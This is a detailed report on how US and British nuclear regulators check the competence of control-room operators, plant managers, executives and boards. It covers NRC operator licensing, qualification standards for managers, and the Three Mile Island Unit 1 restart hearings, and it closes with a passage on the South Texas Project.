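# Qualification requirements for nuclear plant managers and licensee boards, and what AI developers can take from them

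## Who answers for a nuclear plant's safety, and how their competence is checked

Nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat long after the chain reaction stops, and if a plant loses the means to cool it, the fuel can melt and release radioactive material. Governments therefore let only licensed companies run nuclear plants, and they require some proof that the people in charge are competent. The proof required depends on the job. In the United States, a government examiner tests every control-room operator in person, while a plant manager has to meet a written standard of education and experience. The company's directors, who approve the money for the work of both, are usually not tested. Most of these requirements were introduced in the years after an accident.

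### The people, from the control room to the board

Control-room operators work the reactor's controls, watch its instruments and follow written procedures when something goes wrong. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses them in two grades. A reactor operator may handle the controls, and a senior reactor operator may direct the people who do. A shift supervisor, who holds the senior grade in the United States, commands the control room throughout a shift, including on nights and weekends.

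Technical specifications are the operating limits and administrative rules that form part of an American nuclear plant's licence. An older standard version from the NRC gives the shift supervisor command of the control room. It also calls for the highest level of company or site management to sign a directive every year reminding station staff of this. The directive settles in advance who gives orders in the control room when someone who outranks the supervisor, such as a vice-president, is visiting.

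The plant manager (called the "plant superintendent" in older documents) runs the whole site. Under the same NRC text, the plant manager approves in advance every test, experiment or modification that affects nuclear safety, and names in writing who takes over when they are absent. The plant manager's superior is the chief nuclear officer, the executive in charge of a company's nuclear business, which may be one plant or a fleet of a dozen or more. In a fleet, this executive has a large say in how the company divides engineers and money among the plants.

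The chief executive often has other businesses to run, such as gas-fired stations or power lines. American specifications nonetheless give one senior executive, identified by title, corporate responsibility for a plant's nuclear safety. That executive must take any measures needed to keep the staff's performance acceptable. The template leaves the title blank, and in one plant's marked-up copy, held by the NRC, the company filled in its president and chief executive.

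The board of directors appoints the chief executive and approves the budget. Britain's regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), says in its guide for licence applicants, *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), that the board and the leadership team have to establish a sound safety culture, see that the company obeys the law and provide enough money and people.

### The licensee, and why the responsibility rests there

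The company, not any of these people, holds the licence to run the plant, and is usually called the licensee. Under Britain's Nuclear Installations Act 1965, ONR grants a site licence to one named corporate body for one defined site. The company cannot transfer the licence, so a buyer has to apply for its own. If the applicant belongs to a larger group, ONR wants proof that the applicant itself will be the "controlling mind" on the site, although the parent may keep a strategic role in matters such as funding. This leaves a gap, because the directors who decide how much money a plant gets may sit on the board of a company that holds no licence.

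Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a 1994 treaty, each member state must ensure that "prime responsibility" for a nuclear plant's safety rests with the licence holder. The United States, Britain and Japan have all joined it. *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006), published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, adds that the licensee keeps this responsibility for the whole life of the plant and cannot delegate it. Designers and contractors have duties too, but hiring them does not transfer the licensee's responsibility to them. A company that is responsible for a plant is also responsible for its safety, even if it never applied for a licence.

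There are practical reasons to make the company responsible for safety rather than the regulator. Its staff are on site day and night and know which pump has been running hot, and its managers control the money to replace it, while inspectors see only samples. A regulator that made the operating decisions would also end up judging its own work. And a company that only had to follow a detailed rulebook could satisfy every rule and stop looking for hazards the rules had missed. British practice gives this last point particular weight. ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide* on safety documentation explains that most licence conditions set a goal and leave the company to work out the arrangements.

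One objection to this rule is that it gives the main responsibility for safety to the licensee, which earns money when the plant runs and so has the strongest reason not to stop it. The law partly offsets this incentive. British operators are strictly liable for nuclear damage for up to 30 years after the event, so victims need not prove fault. Regulators can withhold permission at each stage of a plant's life. The *Convention on nuclear safety* also requires the state to take steps to ensure that each licence holder meets its responsibility, so a government still has duties after it grants a licence.

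Liability and permissions give a company a motive to be safe, but they do little when a well-meaning company fails to recognise a hazard. Regulators therefore also check the company's competence.

### The safety case

A licensee has to show its reasoning about hazards in a safety case. ONR's *Safety cases*, a guide for inspectors dated June 2026, defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that justifies nuclear safety at each stage of an installation's life. The argument sets out claims, the reasoning behind them, and the facts that support that reasoning. American licensees file a safety analysis report, which serves much the same purpose.

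Take the claim that a reactor can be cooled after losing outside power. Just after shutdown the core still gives off roughly 6 or 7 per cent of its full heat, and a day later about half a per cent, which in a large reactor is still some 15 megawatts. Pumps have to carry that heat away, and the pumps normally run on electricity from the grid. The case might argue as follows:

- The site has several diesel generators, and one alone can drive the pumps that matter.
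- The generators stand in separate rooms, so a single fire cannot stop them all.
- Batteries keep the instruments working until a generator starts.
- The tanks hold enough fuel to last until the grid comes back.

Each of these points needs evidence. Test records show how often the generators start on demand, and a calculation shows that one of them can carry the load. Training records show that crews have practised the procedure. The argument also rests on assumptions, including that no flood will reach the generators. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power and the tsunami that followed knocked out nearly all the diesel generators.

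ONR asks licensees to identify every dependence on services like power and water, and it treats relying on an outside service without enough evidence as a sign of a weak safety case. Another sign is a "good news culture", in which writers play down whatever is difficult or uncertain. The licensee owns the case even when a contractor wrote it, so it needs people who can understand and act on the contractor's work. British regulators call this being an "intelligent customer".

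A safety case also sets out operating limits, maintenance, training and emergency plans, all of which take money and staff time. British licensees normally review the whole case at least every ten years. The review covers the organisation as well as the machinery, including whether the company has the staff and money it will need.

### Four ways of checking competence

The most direct check is for the state to examine the individual. The NRC gives candidates for reactor operator and senior reactor operator a written exam and a practical test in which they must diagnose faults and respond to them. This suits a job where an examiner can say what the right response was. Britain has no such state examination. The licensee decides who is suitably qualified and experienced for work that may affect safety, and appoints the most senior of these people as duly authorised persons, who control and supervise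 operations. ONR checks the company's system for making these decisions, which an applicant must have fully worked out before it applies for a licence.

For some posts, a standard sets the education and experience required, such as a degree and a number of years at a nuclear plant. American plants commit to such a standard for posts from the control room up to the plant manager. The company checks these qualifications when it appoints someone. This keeps out people who are clearly unprepared, but it does not help the company choose between two candidates with the same record, only one of whom listens to bad news.

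A regulator can also judge the organisation as a whole. Under the NRC's *Standard Review Plan*, the manual its staff use to assess applications, reviewers examine a company's corporate management, technical organisation and major contractors when it seeks a construction permit or operating licence, or wants to take over someone else's. ONR assesses whether the company has core safety capability, meaning the knowledge, experience and staff it must keep in-house to stay in control of safety. Because documents alone may not persuade inspectors, ONR may ask for a period of "shadow working", in which the applicant runs itself as if it already held the licence and inspectors watch how its arrangements perform. A new company, or one taking over a site, can expect the longest trial. When a site changes hands, ONR also expects the new licensee to keep most of the existing staff, at least at first,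 because those staff have much of the competence that ONR is licensing.

Finally, experienced staff from other operators carry out peer reviews, in which they visit the plant, watch people at work and report to the management. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American utilities founded in 1979, and the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which dates from 1989, organise most of these reviews. The reviewers have done the jobs they are watching, and can be blunter than an inspector whose findings may each lead to an enforcement case. They cannot take away a licence. The industry generally keeps their reports confidential, so outsiders have trouble telling how strict the reviews are.

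The checks reach different people. In usual American and British practice the pattern is roughly this:

| | State examination | Standard for the post | Regulator's view of the organisation | Peer review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control-room operator | US only | Yes | Through staffing and training | Yes |
| Shift supervisor | US only | Yes | Through staffing and training | Yes |
| Plant manager | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
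| Chief nuclear officer | No | Seldom | Yes | Yes, in company-level reviews |
| Chief executive | No | No | Yes, as part of corporate management | Yes, in company-level reviews |
| Board | No | No | More in Britain than in the US | To some extent |

People with more authority over a nuclear plant face fewer formal tests of competence. One argument for this is that a board works as a group, so one director's ignorance of reactors may not matter if another director knows them well. It is also hard to say what an examination for directors would contain. In Britain, a court can convict a director if a company's safety offence involved their consent, connivance or neglect, and can then disqualify them from running companies. But prosecution comes after the offence, so it doesn't establish beforehand whether a director can follow a safety case.

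### Why managers matter when operators hold the controls

Operators act within minutes, but the condition of the plant they work with depends on decisions managers made months or years earlier. For example, engineers might report that a flood could rise higher than the safety case assumes. The shift supervisor can shut the reactor down if an operating limit requires it, but has no budget to move the diesel generators uphill. The plant manager can ask for the money, and the chief nuclear officer and the chief executive decide how the request ranks against others. The board has to approve large sums.

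A reactor typically shuts down every year or two for refuelling, and much of the heavy maintenance has to be done in those weeks. At an assumed price of 40 dollars per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses nearly a million dollars in sales each day it is shut down. Managers know this when they decide how long the outage will last, and therefore which repairs must wait for the next one. They also decide how many operators to train, which affects how much overtime the crews work.

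IAEA principles require operators of nuclear plants to identify and analyse the precursors of accidents, small failures that could have led to something worse, and to act on them. They also require a management system in which other demands do not compromise safety. Both duties fall mainly on people who do not work at the controls. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, investigators found that the operators had misread the accident and had never received the lessons of a similar event at another plant.

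None of this proves that testing managers would help. A manager may understand a warning and still put off acting on it because the repair is expensive or the boss is impatient, and an examination would not catch that. The value of most of these requirements depends on how far management failures come from ignorance rather than incentives.

The United States began licensing operators in the 1950s and later wrote standards for the managers above them. Three Mile Island exposed the limits of both, and the American industry responded with accredited training and with peer reviews that by the late 1980s put pressure on executives and boards. From the 1990s Britain took a different approach and tested what the licensee itself knows. In Japan, managers and directors of the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned Fukushima Daiichi, had warnings about tsunamis in the years before the 2011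 accident. Afterwards a new regulator had to decide whether the company was fit to run a reactor again. International standards for leaders and staff have developed since 1991. More recently, Britain's ONR has set out what it expects of boards, and the US NRC has been rewriting its staffing rules for new reactor designs. Since 2023 governments have started to ask what the managers and directors of companies building the most advanced AI systems ought to know.

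## The United States from the 1950s: examined operators, written standards for managers

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, to set qualifications for reactor operators and to license them individually. The Act gives no such instruction about their managers, and requires only that a company applying for a licence show whatever technical qualifications the Commission thinks necessary. American practice has kept this division ever since. A binding rule governs the operators' examinations, while managers are covered by a standard that the industry wrote and the NRC endorses in a guide.

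### How the NRC licenses an operator

The binding rule is Part 55 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, usually written 10 CFR Part 55. Most of the text in the eCFR's *Operators' Licenses*, the government's online edition of the rule, dates from 1987. It covers anyone who works a reactor's controls and anyone the company designates to direct that work. "Controls" here means equipment that directly changes the reactor's power or its reactivity, which is the tendency of the chain reaction to speed up or slow down. A vice-president who neither touches nor directs the controls needs no licence. (Part 53, a newer rule, has separate provisions for operators of some new reactor designs.)

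Only the company that will employ a candidate can ask the NRC for the examination, and it must certify that the candidate has finished its training and show that it needs another operator. The National Academy for Nuclear Training, an industry body, sets the entry standards, and the NRC's examination manual, NUREG-1021, refers to them. The edition in force from 2011 required a reactor operator candidate to have a high-school diploma and three years of power plant experience, including at least six months on the site. Candidates must also have made at least five significant changes to reactivity or power, either on the reactor itself or on a simulator that copies its control room. A physician has to find them fit.

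The written examination samples 14 topics, from the physics of fission to emergency procedures. Examiners draw some questions from an analysis of what operators at the plant do, and others from plant documents, including reports of past mishaps. Part 55 sets no pass mark, but NUREG-1021 has long set one of 80 per cent.

The company may write, supervise and mark the written exam, as long as the NRC approves the questions first. For the operating test, the company may only draft the scenarios, and NRC examiners run the test. In one part, candidates walk through the plant and explain equipment and procedures. The other part normally takes place on the simulator, where candidates may have to interpret alarms, keep the core cooled after a failure, and decide whether to activate the emergency plan. Examiners also judge whether candidates work as part of the crew, follow procedures and stay within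 licence limits.

An applicant who fails the examination may apply again after two months, and a third time six months after the second refusal. Each further attempt requires a two-year wait. The NRC can waive the examination for an applicant with extensive recent experience at a comparable plant.

Candidates for senior reactor operator face the same topics and seven more. They must know the conditions in the plant's licence, the reasons for its operating limits, and the company's procedure for approving design changes. They must be able to assess the state of the plant and choose the right procedure in an emergency. Other topics include fuel handling and radiation hazards during maintenance. Under NUREG-1021, they also need at least 70 per cent on the senior-level questions. Much of this material would be useful to a plant manager, who has to decide whether a proposed change is safe and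 whether a limit leaves any room for judgement.

A licence lasts six years and is valid only at the plant named in it. It ends if the operator leaves the company. To stay active, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every calendar quarter. Anyone who falls short must work 40 hours on shift under supervision before returning to the job. Physicians re-examine operators every two years.

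Operators repeat a requalification programme, which includes a written examination, at least every 24 months, and take an operating test every year. They practise events such as a reactor coolant leak and a loss of electrical power every year, and rarer ones such as a broken steam line every two years. The company gives most of these tests, but the NRC approves the programme and can give its own examination. The NRC can also suspend or revoke a licence, for example over a false statement in the application or conduct that makes the plant unsafe.

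One weakness of the system is that it relies on the company, which trains the candidates, may write their examination and then certifies that they have kept up their skills. Part 55 addresses part of this risk by forbidding any activity that compromises an examination, whether or not it is intentional.

The NRC is now preparing to change the rule. A presidential order of May 2025 required it to revise all its regulations, and the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* lists Part 55 among the regulations that one planned rule would amend. The NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) gives 23 November 2026 as the final publication date. But White House reviewers still had the proposal at the start of September, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *OIRA Tracker Fact Sheet* (2026). Hale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026) reported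 on 11 September that the NRC had proposed a broad overhaul of reactor licensing and oversight, probably the same rule. The November date looks optimistic because the NRC must still take public comments, answer them and send the rule back to the White House for a final review.

### A standard for the managers

In 1971 a committee of the American Nuclear Society, a professional association, completed a standard on selecting and training plant staff. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which approves standards that industries write for themselves, published it as ANSI N18.1-1971. The Atomic Energy Commission endorsed it that March in Regulatory Guide 1.8. A regulatory guide describes one method that the regulator's staff will accept for meeting a rule, but a company may propose another.

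For each job, the standard specifies the minimum experience, whether study can replace some of it, and any special requirement, such as a licence. The NRC does not interview candidates for these jobs.

The society renumbered the standard as ANSI/ANS-3.1 and revised it in 1978, and again in 1981 to include the lessons of Three Mile Island. In 1987, eight years after the accident, the NRC issued Revision 2 of its guide, which adopted the 1981 edition for only five positions: shift supervisor, senior operator, licensed operator, shift technical advisor (an engineer who helps the crew diagnose problems) and the radiation protection post. For every other job, including plant manager, the guide kept the 1971 standard.

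That lasted until 2000, when Revision 3 of the NRC's *Qualification and Training of Personnel for Nuclear Power Plants* endorsed the 1993 edition. That edition requires a plant manager to hold or have held a senior operator's licence, or to have equivalent knowledge that the company has certified. It also offered a looser option for the operations manager, who runs the control-room crews and the other operators. Under this option, a candidate's knowledge of plant operations only had to be consistent with the job. The NRC rejected it, presumably because a company could have said this of almost anyone it wanted to appoint.

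Revision 4 followed in June 2019 under the same title. It endorses, with exceptions, the 2014 edition of ANSI's *Selection, Qualification, and Training of Personnel for Nuclear Power Plants* (2014). One reason for the exceptions was a problem with how plants appointed radiation protection managers, who are responsible for limiting radiation doses to workers and the public. NRC inspectors had found that some plants gave the job to unqualified people and others made "temporary" appointments that lasted so long they appeared permanent. The NRC's *Qualification and Training of Personnel for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) says the agency had mistakenly dropped its clarifications about this post from the 2000 revision.

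The 2019 guide limits temporary appointments of unqualified middle managers to one year. During that year, a qualified person who can help with decisions must report directly to the manager. The company may not avoid the limit by appointing one unqualified person after another. At all times, either the operations manager or the senior manager responsible for operations must hold a senior operator's licence. A shift manager directly supervising the plant needs an active licence, which means working the required shifts each quarter.

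The table shows the qualification requirements for three posts under the 1971 standard, which plants that committed to it may still use. It also notes where the NRC or a later edition has changed a requirement.

| Post | Education | Experience | Training | Senior operator's licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant manager | 1971: no degree needed; up to four years of technical study count as experience | 1971: ten years of responsible power plant work, three of them nuclear | 1971: what a candidate normally needs before the senior operator examination | 1971: not needed. 1993: must hold one, have held one, or have certified equivalent knowledge |
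| Operations manager | 1971: no degree needed; up to two years of study or technical training count as experience | 1971: eight years of responsible power plant work, three of them nuclear | Senior operator training, as preparation for the licence | 1971: must hold one. 2019: this manager or the senior manager over operations must hold one |
| Radiation protection manager | 1975 guide: degree in science or engineering, or equivalent | 1975 guide: five further years in radiation protection. 2019: six months on site before a first appointment | 1975 guide: some formal training in radiation protection | Not needed |

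In 1977 the radiation protection manager had to meet a stricter education requirement than the more senior plant manager. The 1971 standard had required five years of experience for the radiation protection post, up to four of which could be training, and the NRC had decided that this did not prepare someone to run a whole programme. Later editions apply degree requirements more widely. Under the 2014 edition, an engineering manager needs a bachelor's degree and four years of related experience, including one at a nuclear plant and one as a supervisor or manager (quoted in American Nuclear Society, 2022).

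### How a voluntary guide becomes binding

Regulatory guides state on their first page that companies need not comply with them. Qualification requirements for a plant manager become binding through a separate process, which begins with the licence application.

NRC rules require an applicant to describe its organisation, who has authority over what, and the qualifications it requires of its staff. The easiest way to describe the qualifications is to cite an edition of the standard that the NRC has already accepted. NRC staff check the description against Section 13.1 of the *Standard Review Plan* and Regulatory Guide 1.8. An applicant that proposes different qualifications has to persuade them that these are good enough.

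The commitment then usually appears in the staff qualifications section of the plant's technical specifications. Because the specifications are part of the licence, the advice becomes binding on that company, in the edition it chose. Appointing an unqualified person can then be a violation, and the company generally needs the NRC's approval to change the wording.

Each plant is bound by its own commitment, so a new edition doesn't automatically apply to existing plants. When the NRC announced Revision 4, it said that it did not intend to impose the guide on companies that already held operating licences, although it could apply it to new applications. This protects companies from having their licences rewritten whenever the standard is revised, but it also means that very old editions stay in use. In *ANS Issues a Response to an Inquiry on ANS-3.1-1978*, the American Nuclear Society answered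 questions from Entergy, a company with several nuclear plants, about an edition that the society had withdrawn long ago. One question was whether a clause on temporary stand-ins could also cover people in permanent posts who did not yet meet all the requirements. The NRC had tried to settle much the same problem in its 2019 guide.

The NRC has offered little evidence that updating the guide makes plants safer. In its *Regulatory Analysis* for Revision 4, it considered withdrawing the guide, which would have cost less, but decided against this because companies and the public would lose the only readily available description of what NRC staff accept. The analysis concludes that the revision will increase safety, but it doesn't estimate by how much or cite any plant where a better-qualified manager would have prevented an event. Its stronger argument is that applicants and reviewers save time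 when they work from the same text.

### What counts as equivalent

Experience requirements look precise until a company has to decide what to count. The NRC's *Clarification of Regulatory Guide 1.8 on Qualification of Radiation Protection Manager* records how the agency handled this in 1977, after Duke Power asked what "a bachelor's degree or equivalent" meant. The NRC answered that any of the following would do:

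- four years of formal schooling in science or engineering
- four years of applied radiation protection work at a nuclear facility
- four years of operating or technical work, or training, in nuclear power
- any mixture of these that adds up to four years.

A technician who had never been to college could meet the requirement with nine years of suitable radiation protection work, four in place of the degree and five as the required professional experience. The NRC reasoned that a good radiation protection manager learns the job almost entirely through practice and supervision. That is plausible for a post whose daily work is practical, but it is a weaker argument for a plant manager, who has to weigh advice from reactor physicists, chemists and structural engineers.

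According to the American Nuclear Society (2024), the 2014 edition may also allow a candidate to replace required experience by completing a training programme based on a systematic analysis of the job. "Related experience" may also come from outside the nuclear industry, if the duties were similar. The 1993 edition, however, stopped counting operators' simulator and classroom time towards their plant experience.

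These provisions widen the field of candidates, which matters to a plant in a rural county that needs a new manager in three months. They also let the company judge whether a candidate's years of experience were of the right kind.

### A worked example: the naval officer

The US Navy has long supplied staff to American nuclear plants. Suppose a company whose licence still refers to the 1971 standard wants to make a former Navy officer its plant manager. She earned a four-year engineering degree, then served eight years, two in training and six in responsible jobs on submarine reactors. Those jobs included engineering officer of the watch, the person in charge of the propulsion plant during a watch.

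She needs ten years of responsible power plant experience, three of them nuclear. Her degree counts for four years, the most that study can contribute, and her six years at sea bring the total to exactly ten. Her naval service also meets the nuclear requirement if the company accepts a submarine's reactor as equivalent to a power station's. The company would have a fair case for doing so, since the NRC's flow chart of eligibility for senior operator training lists engineering officer of the watch among the naval positions that count.

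The last condition is the experience and training that a candidate normally needs before taking the senior operator examination, and she doesn't meet it. Under the NRC's 2000 guide, a candidate without an earlier licence needs three years of responsible nuclear experience, including at least six months at the plant in question. She has never worked at the plant or taken its senior operator course. She could qualify after at least six months on site and the necessary training, without taking the examination.

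The 1971 standard also relaxes the manager's requirements if the plant has a designated deputy who meets the nuclear experience and training requirements. The manager then needs only one year of nuclear experience and doesn't have to be eligible for the examination. With such a deputy in place, the company could appoint her on her first day.

A plant committed to the 1993 edition would have to wait to appoint her, even with the deputy, because her naval qualification is not an NRC licence. She would first need either a licence or a certificate of equivalent knowledge. Becoming operations manager would be even harder. Under the 2019 guide, she would have to pass the NRC's own examination unless the senior manager over operations already held a senior licence.

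Whichever edition applies, the company's calculation covers reactor experience in some detail and management in little. On a submarine she led a small crew under military discipline. At a power station she would manage several hundred employees, many contractors during refuelling, and a budget she would have to defend at headquarters. The 1971 standard has no separate requirement for any of this.

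### Above the plant manager

The formal requirements apply only to jobs at the plant site, with one partial exception. Under the 2000 guide, members of the group that independently reviews the plant's safety work for the company should have at least five years of experience in their own fields. The executives who receive the group's advice have no experience requirement.

No NRC rule requires a chief executive or a director of a nuclear company to have a technical degree, experience at a nuclear plant, or any training in nuclear safety. The training rule, 10 CFR 50.120, names no job above shift supervisor. Directors who join after the NRC has reviewed a company's management for a licence normally face no check on what they know.

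The application has traditionally had to include the names, addresses and citizenship of directors and principal officers. Congress wanted to keep foreign interests from controlling American reactors, and the NRC wrote that concern into its rules. An applicant could meet this requirement even if none of its directors had ever been inside a nuclear plant.

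## The United States after Three Mile Island, 1979 to 1989

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant, and cooling water drained out of the reactor. A gauge showed a high water level in one tank, so the operators thought the system was too full and cut back the flow from the emergency pumps. About half the core melted. Metropolitan Edison, which ran the plant, had trained the operators, and the NRC had examined and licensed them.

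### What the investigators found

President Jimmy Carter asked John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, to lead an inquiry, which reported in October 1979. According to Physics Today, Kemeny's group blamed "people-related problems" more than faulty equipment. Operators' mistakes had turned an incident into a serious accident, but the group traced them to poor training, unclear procedures, a badly designed control room and organisations that had not learned from earlier incidents. The company's training had met the NRC's rules, which Kemeny's group called "shallow", according to Time's *Energy*. An operator could therefore hold a valid licence and still be unprepared for this accident.

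The Kemeny Commission's *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* also argued that running reactors takes special management skills, and that General Public Utilities (GPU), Metropolitan Edison's parent company, had given this too little attention. The report found the NRC so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not put overall safety first. Once NRC staff had labelled a problem "generic", meaning that it affected several plants, they could finish licensing each plant without solving it.

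The NRC also commissioned its own inquiry from Mitchell Rogovin, a Washington lawyer. In January 1980 his team concluded that the main weaknesses in reactor safety lay in management rather than hardware. By then investigators had completed five principal studies, which NRC staff compared in a draft guide, *Personnel Qualification and Training* (1980). The five groups did not agree on every recommendation, but all wanted better technical competence and management oversight.

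### The advisor on shift, and harder examinations

Technical competence was relatively easy to write rules for. In autumn 1979 the NRC told companies to put a shift technical advisor on every shift to help the supervisor. From January 1981 advisors needed about 60 semester hours of college-level engineering and science, roughly half of a bachelor's degree. They also had to learn how the plant would respond to accidents, including ones that combined several equipment failures with operator mistakes.

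Under this arrangement, the advisor had the engineering knowledge and the supervisor had the authority. The advisor could tell the supervisor that the reactor was short of water, but only the supervisor could order the crew to turn the pumps back up.

The NRC made operators' licences harder to get. It raised the overall pass mark to its present level, set a minimum of 70 per cent in each category, and added questions on how heat and water behave in a reactor. Candidates needed more time on simulators and more experience before applying, and senior company managers had to certify them as ready. The NRC's staff planned to run the final simulator tests themselves and to tell managers how their operators had done.

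Experience requirements met more resistance. Several new plants were close to starting up in the early 1980s, and some of their crews had never run a large commercial reactor. Near the end of his term in June 1984, NRC commissioner Victor Gilinsky accused the industry of pressing his colleagues into a "feeble approach toward shift experience requirements", according to the agency's history *Training and Qualification*. He said this suggested that the industry could not yet police its own members.

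NRC staff drafted criteria for management oversight in February 1980 and kept revising them as they tried them out on companies seeking licences. The staff also required new plants to have an on-site group of safety engineers who did not report to the plant's managers. But the main test of the NRC's ability to judge managers came at Three Mile Island.

### Was the company fit to run Unit 1?

Unit 1, the undamaged reactor, was already shut down for refuelling when the accident happened. In July 1979 the five commissioners who head the NRC ordered it to stay shut until a public hearing had shown that the company could run it safely. They appointed a licensing board of one lawyer and two scientists, whose rulings could go to an appeal board and then to the commissioners. The commissioners expected about 60 days of hearings, but according to Judge Stapleton's opinion in *In re Three Mile Island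 Alert, Inc* (1985), the hearings took 155 days and produced a record of more than 100,000 pages.

In March 1980 the commissioners sent the board 13 specific questions, among them:

- whether the chain of command, at the plant and at headquarters, suited safe operation
- what NRC inspectors thought of the managers
- how the company's record of violations and reported mishaps compared with the rest of the industry's
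- whether the managers' conduct during the accident had revealed faults that the company must correct before a restart.

These questions covered what the board should examine, but not how good the answers had to be. The commissioners acknowledged that they had no standards for managing a nuclear plant and told the board to use its own judgement.

The board also had to consider whether the company was honest. The Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC consider a licensee's "character" but does not define the word. In the NRC's *Decision* (1984), the appeal board wrote that it had searched the 1954 debates in Congress and found little more than a passing remark. It then consulted a dictionary and a thesaurus.

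The commissioners set out their own test a year later, in the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (1985). Competence meant having the technical resources and ability to run the reactor safely. Integrity meant candour, truthfulness, willingness to follow the rules and acceptance of responsibility for the public's safety. The commissioners would count only conduct with a rational connection to running a plant, and would look at the whole pattern of that conduct. Much of the case depended on one part of that pattern, the steps the company had taken to correct itself.

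### Cheating on the examinations

As a condition of restart, the commissioners had ordered the NRC to re-examine every operator at Unit 1. The NRC gave the examinations in April 1981, and some sessions had no proctor in the room for long periods. Two shift supervisors cheated extensively on these examinations and on the company's own tests, and two reactor operators cheated on company tests. Both supervisors and one of the operators left the company.

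The licensing board learned of the cheating shortly before it published its first decision, in August 1981. It approved the company's management anyway, but reserved the right to reconsider and appointed a special master to hear the evidence. He concluded that senior managers had neither known of nor encouraged the cheating, but were responsible for the staff's contempt for the examinations.

The special master's most serious finding concerned Michael Ross, the manager of operations. A former employee testified that Ross had boasted of getting the NRC to accept a wider range of exam answers and of keeping the proctor out of the room. Ross said he had only wanted the answer key to match what operators had been taught, but the special master did not believe him. The licensing board, which had called Ross possibly the most important person at Unit 1 for public safety, did not adopt the finding,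 and Ross kept his job.

In July 1982 the licensing board again ruled for the company. It blamed the cheating on unclear responsibility for training and a lack of quality checks, and required independent audits for two years after a restart. The appeal board found this inadequate in May 1984. The licensing board had relied on outside experts who had praised the training programme before anyone knew about the cheating, and had never asked them whether they still thought so. A third round of hearings followed. By then the company had moved to training based on an analysis of the operators' jobs, and in May 1985 the licensing board approved the programme.

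### The falsified leak rates

A reactor's licence limits how fast its cooling water may leak. Operators measure the rate regularly and must shut the reactor down if they cannot fix an excessive leak. Harold Hartman, a former operator at Unit 2, alleged that crews there had manipulated these tests for months before the accident and had falsified or destroyed bad results. Three Mile Island Alert's *TMI Chronology* says that he told NRC investigators in May 1979, and that the investigators neither pursued the allegation nor told the commissioners. The group opposed the restart, so its account is partisan, but the licensing board said in 1981 that it had left the matter out of its decision for lack of information.

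Federal prosecutors took up the case, and in February 1984 Metropolitan Edison pleaded guilty to one criminal count and no contest to six more. The prosecutors said they had no evidence that any director or officer of GPU Nuclear, which had since taken over the plant, knew about the falsification.

More evidence came from GPU's lawsuit against Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer, over the accident. The NRC's staff read the trial record, which led to an investigation. The investigation found that GPU had given inaccurate and incomplete answers to the NRC's formal notice of violations in 1979.

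In July 1984 the NRC staff, who had supported Metropolitan Edison's management in 1981, said that if they had known of this pattern during the hearings, they would probably have concluded that the company did not meet the standard for safe operation.

### A new company and the 1985 decision

GPU had meanwhile replaced much of the organisation that the NRC had set out to judge. In January 1982 GPU moved its reactors into GPU Nuclear, a subsidiary with no other business. By August 1984, eight of the subsidiary's twelve most senior people had joined the group after the accident, and three of the other four had never worked for Metropolitan Edison. About 915 employees worked on Unit 1, up from 315 before the accident, and the training staff had grown from 7 to 55.

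Under pressure from the case, the company also elected three outside directors to its board: the head of a nuclear company, a professor of nuclear engineering and an energy consultant. They formed a safety committee, which had its own staff and sent its reports to the NRC and the public. In February 1985 the commissioners made the enlarged board and its committee a condition of the licence. They also barred anyone who had operated or supervised Unit 2 before the accident from responsible jobs at Unit 1 without the commission's permission. They exempted Ross, whom investigators had cleared over the leak rates.

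On 29 May 1985 the NRC's commissioners voted four to one to lift the shutdown order. They accepted that Metropolitan Edison's managers had failed to provide the leadership the NRC expected, but said they were judging the people who would run the reactor now. They found that none of those people had been personally implicated in wrongdoing. They also had to follow the law, which requires the NRC to lift an emergency order once it has resolved the concerns behind it.

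The company had also asked outsiders to assess it, including Admiral Hyman Rickover, who had created the US Navy's nuclear fleet. *An Assessment of the GPU Nuclear Corporation Organization and Senior Management* (Rickover, 1983) examined the company's competence to operate Unit 1. The commissioners credited the company for seeking such reviews but set aside the reviewers' conclusions because the parties had never had a chance to challenge them at a hearing.

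James Asselstine, the dissenting commissioner, thought his colleagues had dealt with each offence separately and so missed the pattern. GPU Nuclear, he wrote, had faced up to the cheating only when it threatened to delay the restart. The new company had also failed during the clean-up of Unit 2, when its managers let a contractor ignore safety procedures and an engineer who complained suffered retaliation. NRC staff had called GPU Nuclear the most difficult licensee they dealt with on proving that safety equipment would survive an accident. Asselstine also objected that most of the transfers were not permanent. He wanted inspectors on site around the clock for a year, a limit of 25 per cent power for six months, and a director chosen by the NRC from outside the industry.

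Frederick Bernthal voted to restart Unit 1 but thought the NRC should have held more hearings, mainly to earn public confidence. He also pointed out that the same managers were running another reactor, Oyster Creek in New Jersey, and that no commissioner had seriously tried to shut it down. It is hard to see why managers unfit to run Unit 1 would be fit to run Oyster Creek.

Opponents of restarting Unit 1, including the state of Pennsylvania, went to court. Judge Stapleton and his colleagues upheld the decision to allow the restart in 1985, but the law let them consider only whether it was arbitrary or unlawful, so they did not make their own assessment of the managers. Unit 1 restarted that October and ran until 2019.

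### A utility in Texas

The NRC raised the same questions about the South Texas Project before the plant had opened. Houston Lighting and Power was building its first two reactors there and had left much of the work to its contractor, Brown & Root. NRC investigators found faulty construction and learned that construction staff had intimidated the inspectors who checked their work. In 1980 the NRC fined the utility $100,000. The commissioners ordered a hearing on the utility's character and competence, and warned that "abdication of responsibility or abdication of knowledge" could be enough to refuse or revoke a licence.

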